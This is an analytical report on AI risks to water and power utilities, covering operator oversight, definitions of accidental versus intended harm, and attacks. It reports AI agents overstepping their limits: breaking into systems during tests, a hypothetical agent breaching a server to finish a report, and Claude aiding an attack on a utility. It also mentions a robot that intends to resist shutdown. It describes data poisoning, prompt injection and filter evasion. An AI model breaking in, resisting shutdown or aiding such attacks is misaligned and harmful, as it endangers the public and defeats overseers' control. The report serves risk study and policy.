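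In the German train experiment, the clearest improvement came from alerts that pointed to the critical part of the screen. Compared with a simple warning tone, they roughly doubled the odds of finding the reason (an odds ratio of 2.18), which would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 69 per cent. If an AI system misidentifies the problem, however, the same kind of alert could direct the operator's attention to the wrong place.

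Schackmann and colleagues also gave participants a visual search task between alerts to relieve boredom. Overall awareness improved slightly, but the odds of finding the reason for an alert fell by about a third, and workload rose. Computer assistance can also add work. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which it made performance worse because operators still made the decisions themselves and then had to check the computer as well.

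Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to the research reviewed in *Trusting the Tool*. A planner could list the power lines likely to overload tomorrow and then compare that list with the AI's. The method takes time, so it suits scheduling much better than emergencies.

Explanations are a less dependable remedy. The same review cites evidence that they can increase over-reliance, but that they reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. If an AI advises opening a power line, a fluent paragraph of reasons may only make the advice more persuasive. The dispatcher could check the advice if the AI instead listed the three lines that would otherwise overload, because a power-flow program can test that claim. CISA and its partners recommend explainable AI but call it an open question whether current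 techniques are adequate for operational technology (OT).

Showing operators what the automation is doing has also had mixed results. Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, found that it helped when individual components were automated, but not in their third experiment, where the automation took over the steps of a procedure. They advise caution about extending the principle to automation that acts as an agent, as a language model would if a utility used it to carry out operating procedures.

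As one safeguard, the AI Act requires providers to enable human overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* reports that such warnings make people less likely to absorb an AI system's bias. But the task in its third experiment, which had 243 participants, took about 13 minutes, while a dispatcher has to remember the warning through years of mostly correct advice.

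Bainbridge suggests that operators maintain their skills by taking hands-on control for a short period in each shift or, where that is unrealistic, by training regularly on a simulator. Simulators cannot reproduce unknown faults, so she recommends teaching operators general strategies rather than specific responses. She warns against deliberately making the working system fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Operators of the most reliable automation may need the most training, since they get the least practice on the job.

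Trials with professional controllers and AI advice have begun, but they are small. Unmanned Airspace describes one at ENAC, France's civil aviation school, in which eight controllers with more than ten years' experience handled simulated traffic over three days, with and without AI-generated solutions to conflicts. The European project AI4REALNET covers power grids, railways and air traffic, and runs until March 2027, according to AIODP, a catalogue of AI research. CORDIS, the European Union's research database, reports that the project's evaluation plan has 62 indicators and 12 scenarios. Some of the tests simulate failures and cyberattacks, and others measure operators' workload and trust, though high trust would be a good result only if operators stopped trusting the AI when it was wrong.

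## Accidental and intended harm: definitions and borderline cases

Accidental harm is harm that no person involved aimed to cause, although it may still be someone's fault. Intended harm is harm that a person aimed to cause, or accepted as the means to an aim. For example, a dispatcher who misses an AI system's error and one who sees it and lets it continue can cause the same blackout, but they differ in what they knew and wanted. To apply these definitions to a real event, an investigator has to establish whose intention is in question and exactly what that person intended.

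### Whose intention, and what it covers

An AI controller at a waterworks involves at least four parties: the developer that trained it, the utility that operates it, the employee who uses it, and outsiders who can reach its network or data. If the controller drains a reservoir, the developer may have built it to do so, an employee may have entered a false target out of spite, or an outsider may have altered the level readings. It may also be that nobody intended the harm, for example if the controller's reward function penalises pumping more than an empty reservoir. One organisation can have several roles, as when a utility trains its own model.

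A person may intend an act without intending its result. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian. As Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) explain in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off because they feared an over-sensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers intended to disable the brake, but nobody intended the death, so whether the event was intentional depends on whether the question is about the act or the result.

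A foreseen side effect is harder to classify as accidental or intended. LawShelf, which offers online law courses, uses the example of a woman who bombs an aeroplane to kill two of the hundred people on board, knowing that the other 98 will also die. A simple test for separating the two groups is whether the plan would have failed if the harm had not occurred. Her plan would still have succeeded if the 98 had survived.

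### Five grades, from purpose to blameless accident

The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962, gives the best-known scale of such states of mind, with four grades. It is a template for legislatures and has no legal force itself, but many US states have adopted it in whole or in part, according to Open Casebook's *The Model Penal Code's Answer*. New Jersey uses the same four grades in the *General requirements of culpability* of its Revised Statutes (2022). The fifth row of the table, blameless accident, covers cases where none of the four applies.

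| Grade | State of mind about the harm | Example: a hill district runs out of water |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing it is the person's conscious object | An employee switches off the pumps because she wants the district to go dry |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that it is practically certain | A manager switches off the pumps for an evening to save on electricity, sure that the district will go dry |
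| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | The manager thinks there is a one-in-three chance and does it for the same saving |
| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk, but is not | The manager never opens the demand forecast, which clearly shows the risk |
| Blameless accident | None of these | The manager checks the forecast and leaves ample water, but a hidden flaw bursts the main |

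The Code applies these grades separately to a person's conduct, its result and the surrounding circumstances. Uber's engineers purposely switched off the brake, but their grade for the death depends on how large a risk they knew about, or should have known about, and whether anything justified taking it.

Recklessness and negligence both involve a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and they differ only in whether the person is aware of it. Both also require a "gross deviation" from the behaviour the law expects. A shift worker who misreads one gauge on a busy night may therefore have been careless without being negligent in the Code's sense. Such ordinary carelessness falls between negligence, the Code's lowest grade, and a blameless accident.

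Under the Code, a person counts as knowing a fact if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe it does not. A manager who strongly suspects that a controller is faulty, and leaves the engineers' report unopened for that reason, can therefore count as knowing about the fault. This rule applies only to existing facts, so knowledge of a future result, such as a district losing its water, still requires practical certainty.

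If an offence requires one grade, proof of a higher grade is also enough. But purpose depends on what a person wants, while the middle grades depend on what the person believes. An intruder who tries to cause a blackout by guessing a power station's password, with one chance in a thousand of getting in, causes it purposely if the guess succeeds, whereas the manager who was 99 per cent sure the taps would run dry caused that only knowingly.

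Knowledge is also the hardest grade to classify as either accident or intent. The manager's saving did not depend on the taps running dry, so the harm was neither an aim nor a means, and it counts as accidental by the definition above. But few people on the hill would call it an accident. In such cases it is clearer to name the grade than to call the harm accidental or intended.

### Five ways of sorting harm from AI

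The most detailed of the main classifications comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington. Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, divides harm into six mechanisms, three intentional and three unintentional. The intentional ones differ in who means harm:

- Harm by design: the developer builds the system for a harmful purpose.
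- AI misuse: a user turns a system to harm against the developer's intentions.
- Attacks on AI systems: an outsider causes harm by means of a cyberattack on the system.

The unintentional ones differ in what goes wrong:

- AI failures: the system makes errors, malfunctions, degrades or produces biased results.
- Failures of human oversight: the people supervising the system do not catch or overrule its errors.
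- Integration harm: the system works as intended, but in a setting where it does damage.

One of Hoffmann's examples of integration harm comes from a public service. In 2016, Chicago police introduced ShotSpotter, a system that listens for gunfire. Its alerts sent officers out about 70 times a day, doubling the earlier number of dispatches, and officers then took longer to reach people who had called 911. The delays did not require an equipment fault, and nobody intended them.

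Hoffmann derived the mechanisms from more than 200 cases in the AI Incident Database, a non-profit collection of reported harms and near misses, and then tested them on a random sample of 200. AI failures contributed to 89 of these incidents (44.5 per cent), more than any other mechanism. In another 48 (24 per cent), Hoffmann could not tell harm by design from misuse, because outsiders seldom learn which model was involved or what its makers built it for. Both mechanisms are intentional, so it was unclear in these cases whether the developer or the user intended the harm.

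The counts show less clearly how often it was uncertain whether anyone meant harm, because Hoffmann assumed that the harm in borderline cases was unintentional unless there was evidence to the contrary. This rule is reasonable for someone without access to a company's internal records, but it counts some reckless harm, and perhaps some knowing harm, as unintentional. The database also depends on journalists, who prefer striking stories, and it covers everything from wrongful arrests to fake pornography, so its proportions are a poor guide to what will go wrong in a control room.

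The 2024 critical infrastructure guidelines from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) divide AI risks into three categories: attacks using AI, attacks targeting AI systems, and failures in AI design and implementation (Industrial Cyber, *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*). The first two require an attacker, and the third covers nearly everything else. *Security Snippets*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells, lists inconsistent maintenance, brittle systems, and too much or too little reliance on AI under the third. That category therefore includes both unexpected failures for which no one is to blame and dangers that managers knowingly ignored. The difference may not matter much to an engineer repairing the system, but a regulator would want to separate the two.

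Zwetsloot and Dafoe start from the common division of AI risks into misuse, in which people use AI unethically, and accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended. They object that both categories cover only the last step before the harm. They add a third perspective, structure, which covers the incentives and surroundings that make a harmful last step likely. They compare it to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. In the Uber case, the engineers were under pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit, so replacing one engineer with a more careful one might have changed little.

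*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), by researchers led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), separates accidental from intended harm differently. It collects 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and classifies each by who causes it, whether it is intentional and when it arises. A risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is an unexpected one. By this test, the manager who was sure the taps would run dry caused that intentionally. If a criminal's malicious program spread to a hospital that the criminal never expected it to reach, the damage there would be unintentional.

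The cause of a risk can be coded as "AI" as well as "human", which allows for systems that pursue goals of their own. In 21 per cent of the coded risks, the earlier frameworks either left the cause unclear or described an interaction between people and AI. The repository classifies descriptions of risks, not events, so these figures reflect how researchers write about AI rather than how often each kind of harm occurs. A second classification, which the MIT AI Risk Initiative sets out in *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, sorts the same risks by subject. It has separate domains for malicious actors and for system failures, and competition between developers falls outside both.

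The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a panel of experts wrote for governments, divides AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two correspond roughly to intended and accidental harm. Systemic risks, such as effects on employment, come from widespread use of AI and can arise without a fault or an attacker.

### Is a two-way split worth keeping?

The best reason to divide harm into accidental and intended, and the one Hoffmann gives, is that the division helps to identify whom a remedy must reach. If an outsider has altered a reservoir's level readings, the utility can block that person's access, and the police can look for someone with a motive. If the harm instead comes from a badly chosen reward in the AI's training, there is nobody to keep out, and the developer has to retrain it with a better one.

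The division is less useful for accidental harm. Hoffmann notes that an attacker or a malicious user is a single target for countermeasures, whereas harm from poor oversight or a bad setting usually requires action by several groups. A regulator who knows only that the harm was unintentional cannot tell which groups need to act, only that looking for a culprit with a motive will not solve the problem.

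Hoffmann also concedes the main objection, that intentionality is a spectrum. Some harm is unforeseeable and some is clearly deliberate, but many incidents happen because developers and operators neglected to consider the effects or recklessly disregarded harm they could easily have foreseen.

Krueger (2023) takes the objection further in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. The post concerns catastrophes that could threaten humanity, but the argument applies equally to a blackout. Krueger argues that calling a disaster an accident absolves people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did, and adds in the discussion that harm is not an accident if it was a known side-effect. Calling the disaster misuse, in Krueger's view, suggests that these people set out to do evil, when most were only willing to accept a risk to others for a large benefit to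 themselves.

Several readers replied that "accident" does not have that meaning in engineering. Rohin Shah pointed out that people speak of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and blame Boeing for them. Steven Byrnes cited the US presidential commission on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, whose report assigned plenty of blame. Olivier Coutu sided with Krueger, on the grounds that road-safety specialists are giving up the word because it sounds like an excuse.

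Much of this dispute is about the word "accidental", and a definition that allows accidental harm to be someone's fault can settle that part. Krueger's other point still applies under that definition. A two-way split puts reckless companies in the same category as unlucky ones, so a reader who sees only the label cannot tell them apart. The two-way split is useful for choosing where to look for a remedy, but the five grades are better for judging the people involved.

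### Four borderline cases

The table below gives the category that seems to fit each of four cases best: a utility that postpones a known repair, a vendor that reduces a safety margin, extortionists who want only money, and an operator who blacks out one district to save the grid. AI is assumed to play a part in all four, and the extortionists are assumed to use it to break in.

| Classification | Postponed repair | Trimmed margin | Extortion | Deliberate local blackout |
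|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann (CSET) | AI failure | AI failure | AI misuse | Harm by design |
| DHS | Design and implementation | Design and implementation | Attack using AI | None |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident | Accident or structure | Misuse | None |
| Slattery and colleagues (MIT) | Depends on what managers expected | Depends on what the vendor expected | Intentional | Intentional |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Malfunction | Malfunction | Malicious use | None |

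#### A known repair, postponed

Suppose a water utility's engineers discover that its AI controller misjudges demand in hard frost. A corrected model exists, but the managers put off installing it until the next budget year. If there is a 1 per cent chance each month that the fault will cut off water to a district, the chance is about 11 per cent over a year and 45 per cent over five years. Managers who delay for five years make sixty minor-looking decisions to wait another month, without ever deciding to run a 45 per cent risk.

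The harm is accidental however long the delay, because nobody aims to cause it. How blameworthy the managers are depends on what they knew and why they waited. Managers who have read the engineers' report and wait only to save money are probably reckless. If they never asked for a report on a controller that was behaving strangely, they are more likely negligent. But there can be good reasons to wait, because an untested update can do more damage than the fault it removes, as CrowdStrike's customers found in July 2024. A utility that spends two months testing the corrected model while running the pumps by hand on frosty nights may be acting with great care.

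Under the Code, a person is generally liable for an omission only if the law imposes a duty to act. The managers might argue that they only failed to install the new model, but the utility also kept running the old one every day, which is conduct. Even if it were only an omission, most utilities have a duty to maintain their supply.

#### A safety margin, trimmed to save money

A vendor sells grid controllers that keep power lines below 90 per cent of their rated capacity. To offer customers cheaper operation, it raises the limit to 97 per cent. The change is deliberate, but any harm that results is unintended, because the vendor profits most if no line ever fails.

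Trimming a margin is not wrong in itself, because no margin removes all risk. A vendor may be justified in doing so if years of measurements show that the old limit was needlessly strict. But suppose the vendor has 5,000 sites, and the change raises the yearly chance of a dangerous failure at each one from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. The risk to each customer is still small, but the chance of at least one dangerous failure across all the sites within a year rises from 39 per cent to more than 99 per cent.

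The vendor could then be practically certain that the change will harm someone, without any idea whom. Whether this amounts to knowledge or only to recklessness depends on how the result is described, since "a failure at this site" remains unlikely while "a failure at one of our sites" is close to certain. Certainty under the broader description cannot be enough to condemn the vendor, because a company that sells a million sound cars is also practically certain that someone will die in one of them. A careful company can justify the remaining risk, for example because it has already taken the precautions whose burden is small compared with the harm they prevent.

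Competition complicates the choice of remedy more than the grade of fault. If every rival has cut its safety margin, a vendor that refuses to do so may lose its customers to the others, and the grid will be no safer. A minimum margin for the whole industry would then help more than one vendor's refusal. Competitive pressure explains why a vendor took the risk, but the vendor was still aware of it. Similarly, Uber's engineers knew that emergency braking was off, even though they feared losing their unit.

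#### Extortionists who want only money

On 7 May 2021 a criminal group called DarkSide locked office computers at Colonial Pipeline, whose network carries nearly half the fuel used on the US East Coast, and demanded a ransom. AI had no known part in the attack. The company shut the pipeline down itself, as a precaution, and paid about $4.4 million. It began to restart the flow on 12 May, after drivers had emptied many filling stations. DarkSide said publicly that its goal was to make money and not to create problems for society.

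DarkSide's statement describes a motive of gain, which does not make the harm accidental. The group locked the computers to get paid, so it intended that harm even if it took no pleasure in it. Its willingness to unlock them for money made its purpose conditional, but a conditional purpose still counts under the Code.

Whether the group intended the fuel shortage is less clear. It needed Colonial to be unable to work normally, but it did not need filling stations in the Carolinas to run dry, and the company itself decided to stop the flow. The shortage therefore looks more like a side effect than a means, and probably counts as recklessness, or as knowledge if the group was practically certain that the company would have to shut down. One attack can thus cause intended harm to a company and reckless harm to millions of drivers. If the group had locked the computers that operate the pumps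 and demanded money to restart them, the stoppage itself would have been the means, and so intended.

#### One district blacked out to save the grid

A dispatcher sees that the lines into a city are overloaded and disconnects one district of 50,000 customers for two hours. The dispatcher wants the district to lose power, since the plan fails if it stays connected. Under the Code, this is purpose, the highest grade. The manager who never opened the forecast is three grades below the dispatcher and two below a manager who was sure of the harm.

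The dispatcher may still have done the right thing. The planned cut removes 100,000 customer-hours of supply. If doing nothing carries a 40 per cent chance that 2 million customers will lose power for ten hours, the expected loss is 8 million customer-hours, or 80 times as much. The grades describe a state of mind, and the Code deals with justification separately, so an intended loss of service is not necessarily wrongful.

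Three of the five classifications cover only things that have gone wrong, so this case does not fit them. It does fit Hoffmann's category of harm by design, which includes systems whose harm society accepts, chiefly in defence and policing. Hoffmann argues that governance should then limit the harm to what is necessary, within clear rules that people can contest. The same standard suits a program that selects districts for disconnection. The intention belongs to the people who set the program's objective and limits beforehand, as it did with the relays that disconnected British customers in August 2019.

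The justification covers only the harm that the rescue requires. It weakens if the program always disconnects the poorest district because complaints from there cause the utility the least trouble, or if it cuts off a hospital when cutting off a warehouse would have been enough. A patient at home may also die when a ventilator loses power. The dispatcher did not intend that death but could have foreseen the risk, and whether taking that risk was justified depends partly on how the utility prepared, such as by keeping a list of such patients and giving them batteries. It also depends on why the grid was short of power. A company that sheds load every winter because it refuses to pay for adequate reserves can justify each disconnection at the time and still be reckless in its planning.

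## Intended harm: attacks made with AI and attacks on AI controllers

A person who wants to cut off a town's water can use an AI system to plan or carry out an attack on the utility, or can corrupt the data, inputs or instructions of an AI system that the utility runs. According to S&P Global, the US Department of Energy's security office, CESER, pointed out in 2024 that attackers can use AI even against a utility that does not use it.

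### How an attacker can mislead a working AI system

A controller acts on its readings, so an intruder who falsifies them can make it do the wrong thing even when its software has no fault. Suppose a reservoir has fallen to one metre, but an intruder has changed the level signal to four metres. The controller leaves the pumps off, as it would if the reservoir were full. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes the same weakness at a water treatment works, where false readings could hide a dangerous mixture until it reached the public supply.

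False readings can mislead both fixed-rule and learned controllers, but engineers can read the thresholds only in a fixed-rule one. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, warns that attackers can construct inputs that make an AI system produce results they choose. Attackers still have to keep the false readings consistent with one another. For example, a steady reservoir level cannot be right if the flow meters show more water leaving than entering.

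Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a model learns from. Suppose a utility uses 1,000 past records to train a model to detect worn pump bearings, and 20 of those records come from bearings about to fail. An attacker who relabels those 20 as healthy changes 2 per cent of the data, but leaves the model with no examples labelled as failing. If the utility tests the model on records with the same false labels, the model may get a perfect score. A pump may fail months after the tampering, and the failure can look like ordinary wear. Utility Dive reports a similar example from CESER, in which a poisoned model never finds that oil and gas equipment needs maintenance.

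Attackers can manipulate a language model by planting instructions in the documents it reads, a technique called prompt injection. The model receives both its operator's orders and these documents as text, and it can confuse the two. A maintenance report might contain a hidden instruction to ignore an alarm. If the model only writes summaries, the dispatcher gets a misleading summary. If it is an agent with access to the control system, it could act on the false instruction itself.

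These weaknesses are hard to patch. A programmer can often fix an ordinary software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but a poisoned model has no faulty lines to change, because the false records have slightly shifted a great many of its learned numbers. The utility has to find those records, retrain the model without them and test the result as a new version. Planted instructions exploit the model's ability to follow written instructions, the same ability that makes it useful. A filter can block known wordings, but even if it stops 99 per cent of attempts, an attacker who tries 100 independent wordings has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through.

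*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) argues that human operators currently form a non-digital barrier between attackers and physical effects, and help systems recover after an attack. Replacing them with AI could therefore make a utility easier to attack and slower to restore. The protection operators provide depends on what they can check. An operator who sees only the falsified level reading has no better information than the controller, but one who can telephone a worker at the reservoir can check the actual level.

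Concern about attacks on utilities' own AI is based mainly on warnings and analysis of this kind. In the best-documented incidents of 2026, the attackers targeted ordinary control equipment.

### Attacks on water and power operators in 2026

The widest campaign affected American waterworks. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* reports that CISA saw malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the water sector in July 2026, most often programmable logic controllers (PLCs). The targets were in at least 12 states, and CISA said none of the attacks had caused significant disruption. Sabin's *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (2026) reports that hackers affected the water pressure in some towns, and officials there advised people to boil their water as a precaution. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking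 industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) reports that US agencies have also tracked a group they believe to be affiliated with Iran, which has attacked controllers in water, energy and government facilities since at least March.

The clearest official evidence that attackers used AI came in August, when five US agencies warned of a campaign against Siemens PLCs. WaterISAC's *Joint Cybersecurity Advisory* (2026) says the attackers used AI-generated scripts disguised as legitimate monitoring tools. The warning covered safety controllers as well as ordinary ones, which is worrying because a plant relies on its safety controllers when the others fail. But the agencies described the activity as "reconnaissance and capability development" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE, and EPA Warn of Active AI-Assisted Attacks*). This is evidence that the attackers used AI to prepare, not that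 AI-written code caused the pressure changes.

The Telegraph reported that Iran-backed hackers had broken into a British power plant, prompting a four-day shutdown but not affecting the country's wider supply. Sabin notes that the type of plant and the devices involved remain unknown. Experts told Sabin that AI had reduced the time and expertise hackers need to understand specialised equipment, though it had not fundamentally changed how they break in. Previously, hackers might have had to obtain a device or study its manuals to understand it.

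Attackers used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models in an attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, in January 2026. Claw Times, a news site relaying a report by the security company Dragos, says that Claude did most of the technical work and identified industrial control systems as a valuable target without being told to look for them. Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts* reports that the attackers found monitoring interfaces but failed to breach the operational controls.

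Attackers can also do physical damage without any known help from AI. Yeni Şafak mentions a recent French case in which hackers manipulated supermarket refrigeration systems to spoil food and start fires.

### The Frenos tests of October 2026

Frenos, a security vendor, tested how well 10 AI models could plan attacks on industrial systems such as those of waterworks. It ran 16,980 tests, of which 13,884 covered individual decisions, 2,520 were attempts at a complete attack plan and 576 were simulated runs. The models received information about a target and had to put together the steps towards a set objective. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, and Yeni Şafak give these success rates for complete plans:

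| Models | Successful plans |
|---|---|
| Three strongest commercial models | 89.5–92.9% |
| Three other models that Frenos considered frontier models | 17.9–31.9% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Anyone can download and run open-weight models, so their developers cannot cut off an attacker's access. These models' lower scores are therefore some reassurance, although Sabin expects freely available models to catch up.

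Frenos said that it supplied the information about the targets and used simulated environments, and that the models sometimes left out critical steps or assumed access they did not have. It also said its tests did not show that AI could find targets or carry out attacks without human direction. But its technical chief, Harry Thomas, said the set-up was fairly simple and that better supporting software could have improved the results. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders cannot repeat the tests. It also sells protection, which gives it a commercial interest in alarming results.

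An attack plan can fail at many points before it damages anything. The attacker needs access to the real network and an accurate picture of the plant, which may differ from its drawings. They also need to know how the physical process will respond. Closing a valve might burst a pipe in one plant but cause no damage in another, where a relief valve opens or an operator takes over by hand. According to Help Net Security, a lack of this knowledge, more than a lack of access, keeps attackers from wrecking plants.

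The barrier may weaken. Help Net Security reports that the security company Kaspersky believes industrial firms are entering their operational technology (OT) problems into public AI models, and that attackers will eventually benefit from the accumulated knowledge. A badly planned attack can also do harm, because industrial systems can be sensitive to unexpected traffic and commands. Sabin notes that even an unsuccessful attack could disrupt an essential service.

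### GovAI's case against a $100 billion trigger

According to TechInformed, AI developers increasingly make "if-then" commitments. If a model reaches a defined level of capability, the developer must apply safeguards it set out beforehand. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) says such a threshold should be clear, evidence-based and usable in practice. In July 2026 the research organisation GovAI examined one possible threshold, an AI-enabled attack on the US grid that causes $100 billion in damage. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, by Matthew van der Merwe, concludes that this event would be a poor trigger for costly safeguards designed specifically against it.

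Such an attack would have to leave about 100 million people without power for roughly a week, or 16.8 billion person-hours. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how Russian military hackers cut off power to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine for several hours in 2015. If that outage lasted six hours, it came to about 1.2 million person-hours. The $100 billion attack would be about 14,000 times larger, which is consistent with GovAI's estimate of four orders of magnitude more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. Even the Iberian blackout of 2025 was less than a twentieth the size of the $100 billion attack.

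Other estimates are similar. Dragos and the consultancy Brattle put the damage from an attack that cuts off 100,000 customers at nearly $39 million a day, according to Energy Central's *Grid-scale battery energy storage systems face heightened risk of cyberattack*. At that rate, a week-long blackout affecting 100 million people would cost between $91 billion and $137 billion, if each customer account serves two or three people. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, estimated that insured losses could reach $71 billion or more in a scenario where a blackout affects 93 million people (Fortune, 2015). It used a benchmark likelihood of 1 in 200.

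GovAI considers two routes to the $100 billion event. Attackers could physically damage critical equipment, or they could trigger a cascade and then keep the grid from recovering. Starting a blackout would not be enough, because damage from cyberattacks is often reversible (Johansmeyer, 2025). Burnt-out transformers are an exception, because replacements can take years.

GovAI found no single technical obstacle that decides the outcome on either route. The main constraint seems to be the capacity to coordinate different skills in attacks on dozens to hundreds of targets. The number of targets matters because each intrusion could alert defenders. If the chance of that were 5 per cent, to take a hypothetical figure, one intrusion would probably go unnoticed, but the chance of 100 independent intrusions all going unnoticed would be only about 0.6 per cent. To have an even chance, the attackers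 would need to reduce the risk of detection at each site to about 0.7 per cent.

The argument about the trigger then depends on who might attack. If AI enabled people with little skill to cause a $100 billion blackout, it would probably pose more serious risks in other fields too. Those fields might include bioterrorism and computer worms, since GovAI's *Threat Modeling* lists separate reports on them. The most capable states may already be able to mount the attack without AI, and outside active conflict the prospect of retaliation or escalation appears to deter them. It is therefore unclear how making the attack easier for them would affect the risk.

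A $10 billion attack appears "qualitatively easier", and GovAI thinks it may give a more useful threshold. At the same cost per person, it would leave about 10 million people without power for a week, or 70 million for a day. The highest estimate of the US cost of the August 2003 blackout was on this scale, although the blackout was not an attack.

### Skill, motive and the fear of retaliation

Better AI threatens GovAI's premise about skill more directly than its other premises. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that a shortage of experts is the main reason cyberattacks have not had broad, lasting effects, and that AI agents will ease this shortage. If agents could do the work of hundreds of specialists, coordination might stop being the main constraint. But Sulmeyer also lists the difficulty of predicting an attack's effects as a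 constraint, and does not expect AI to ease every constraint equally. Prediction is especially hard on a power grid, where one failure can cascade into others.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) suggests that terrorist groups and other small organisations may be more willing than states to attack essential utilities, because they are less accountable or less afraid of retaliation. GovAI replies that such groups would then have more dangerous uses for the same AI. This reply is convincing if the safeguards against those uses restrict access to the whole model, but a filter that blocks only questions about biological weapons would not protect the grid.

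The threat of retaliation probably deters states from the largest attacks in peacetime. Paul Nakasone, a former head of the US National Security Agency, says in Axios' *The Big One* (2026) that the United States would respond to a direct attack, and not necessarily only in cyberspace. But states also attack during conflicts. Zonouz (2026), in *America hacked Venezuela’s grid to literally turn off the lights*, describes an American operation on 3 January 2026, and CSIS's *Iran Conflict Heightens Cyber Threats to U.S. Energy Infrastructure* connects the danger facing American energy systems with the conflict with Iran. The attacks on US water systems, by contrast, caused only limited disruption. The attackers may have held back, or they may have been unable to do more.

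Deterrence also depends on the victim identifying the attacker. If G is the attacker's gain, R the cost of retaliation and a the chance of being identified, a purely calculating attacker holds back when:

a × R > G

For example, if an attacker would gain 10 from an attack and lose 50 from retaliation, a 50 per cent chance of being identified deters the attack, but a 10 per cent chance does not. *Superintelligence Strategy* and *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* both warn that AI could make attacks harder to trace. However, a blackout costing $100 billion would prompt a far more thorough investigation than a drop in one town's water pressure, and a government might retaliate on strong suspicion alone.

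States can also choose attacks too small to provoke a clear response. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, notes that attackers can adjust a cyberattack from temporary disruption to permanent damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a scenario in which a highly capable group wants the option to cut off about a million American customers during a future crisis. The group aims to cause billions of dollars in damage, but not enough to trigger "unequivocal retaliation". SecurityBrief reports that a group Dragos calls ELECTRUM tried to affect heat, power and renewable energy facilities in Poland. These examples support GovAI's preference for a lower threshold, but they also suggest that even $10 billion may be too high to cover the attacks states are most willing to make.

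Fear of retaliation cannot prevent harm that a state causes by accident. Nakasone raised the possibility that a state with hidden access to a food or water system could lose control of an AI agent there and cause an outage. The state would have intended the break-in but not the outage. The experts Axios consulted tended to think accidental escalation was at least as likely as a targeted attack.

Models released since July 2026 are mainly relevant to GovAI's premise about skill. Frenos's results suggest that the best models can now do much of the planning, though nobody outside the company can tell whether its top three were released before or after GovAI's report. The tests did not cover coordinated attacks on dozens of real sites, which GovAI considers the harder part. OpenAI's agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, that summer, but it runs a software platform, not a power grid. The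 Center for AI Safety argues that AI able to carry out an entire attack on essential utilities without human help could become a weapon comparable with nuclear arms. Such an ability would undermine GovAI's premise, but neither the Frenos tests nor the attacks on utilities in 2026 demonstrate it. A better model would make a state less vulnerable to retaliation only if it helped the state hide its involvement. For now, the newer evidence strengthens the case for a threshold at or below $10 billion more than the case for one at $100 billion.

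## When the AI system itself takes the harmful step

Suppose a water utility asks an AI agent for a report on its pumps. Some of the records are on a server the agent has no permission to access, so it breaks in, and the break-in stops the pumps. The harm counts as accidental because no person intended it, even though the agent worked towards the break-in step by step and used it to finish its task. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, although nobody had wanted them to.

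### What it means for a machine to intend an outcome

Engineers can ascribe an intention to a machine without claiming that it is conscious. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) say, roughly, that an agent intends an outcome if it takes an action that it would not have taken if the action had no effect on that outcome. They assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number for how good a result is by the agent's own measure.

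Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, adapt the idea to machine-learning systems. Suppose an agent takes action a when it could have taken action b. In the simplest version of their definition, the agent intends an outcome o if b would have been at least as good as a, provided that b was also guaranteed to bring about o:

U(b, with o guaranteed) ≥ U(a)

Here U is the agent's expected utility. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, Bob would leave the garage alone, so he intends to get the money. If the car were doomed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he does not intend to destroy it, even though he knows it will burn. Bob's intent to get the money is what lawyers call direct intent. Indirect intent is broader and includes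 side effects that are almost certain, such as the loss of the car.

The definition also covers the steps an agent needs to take to reach its goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and operate the machine. If it resists being switched off because it could not otherwise finish the task, it also intends to resist.

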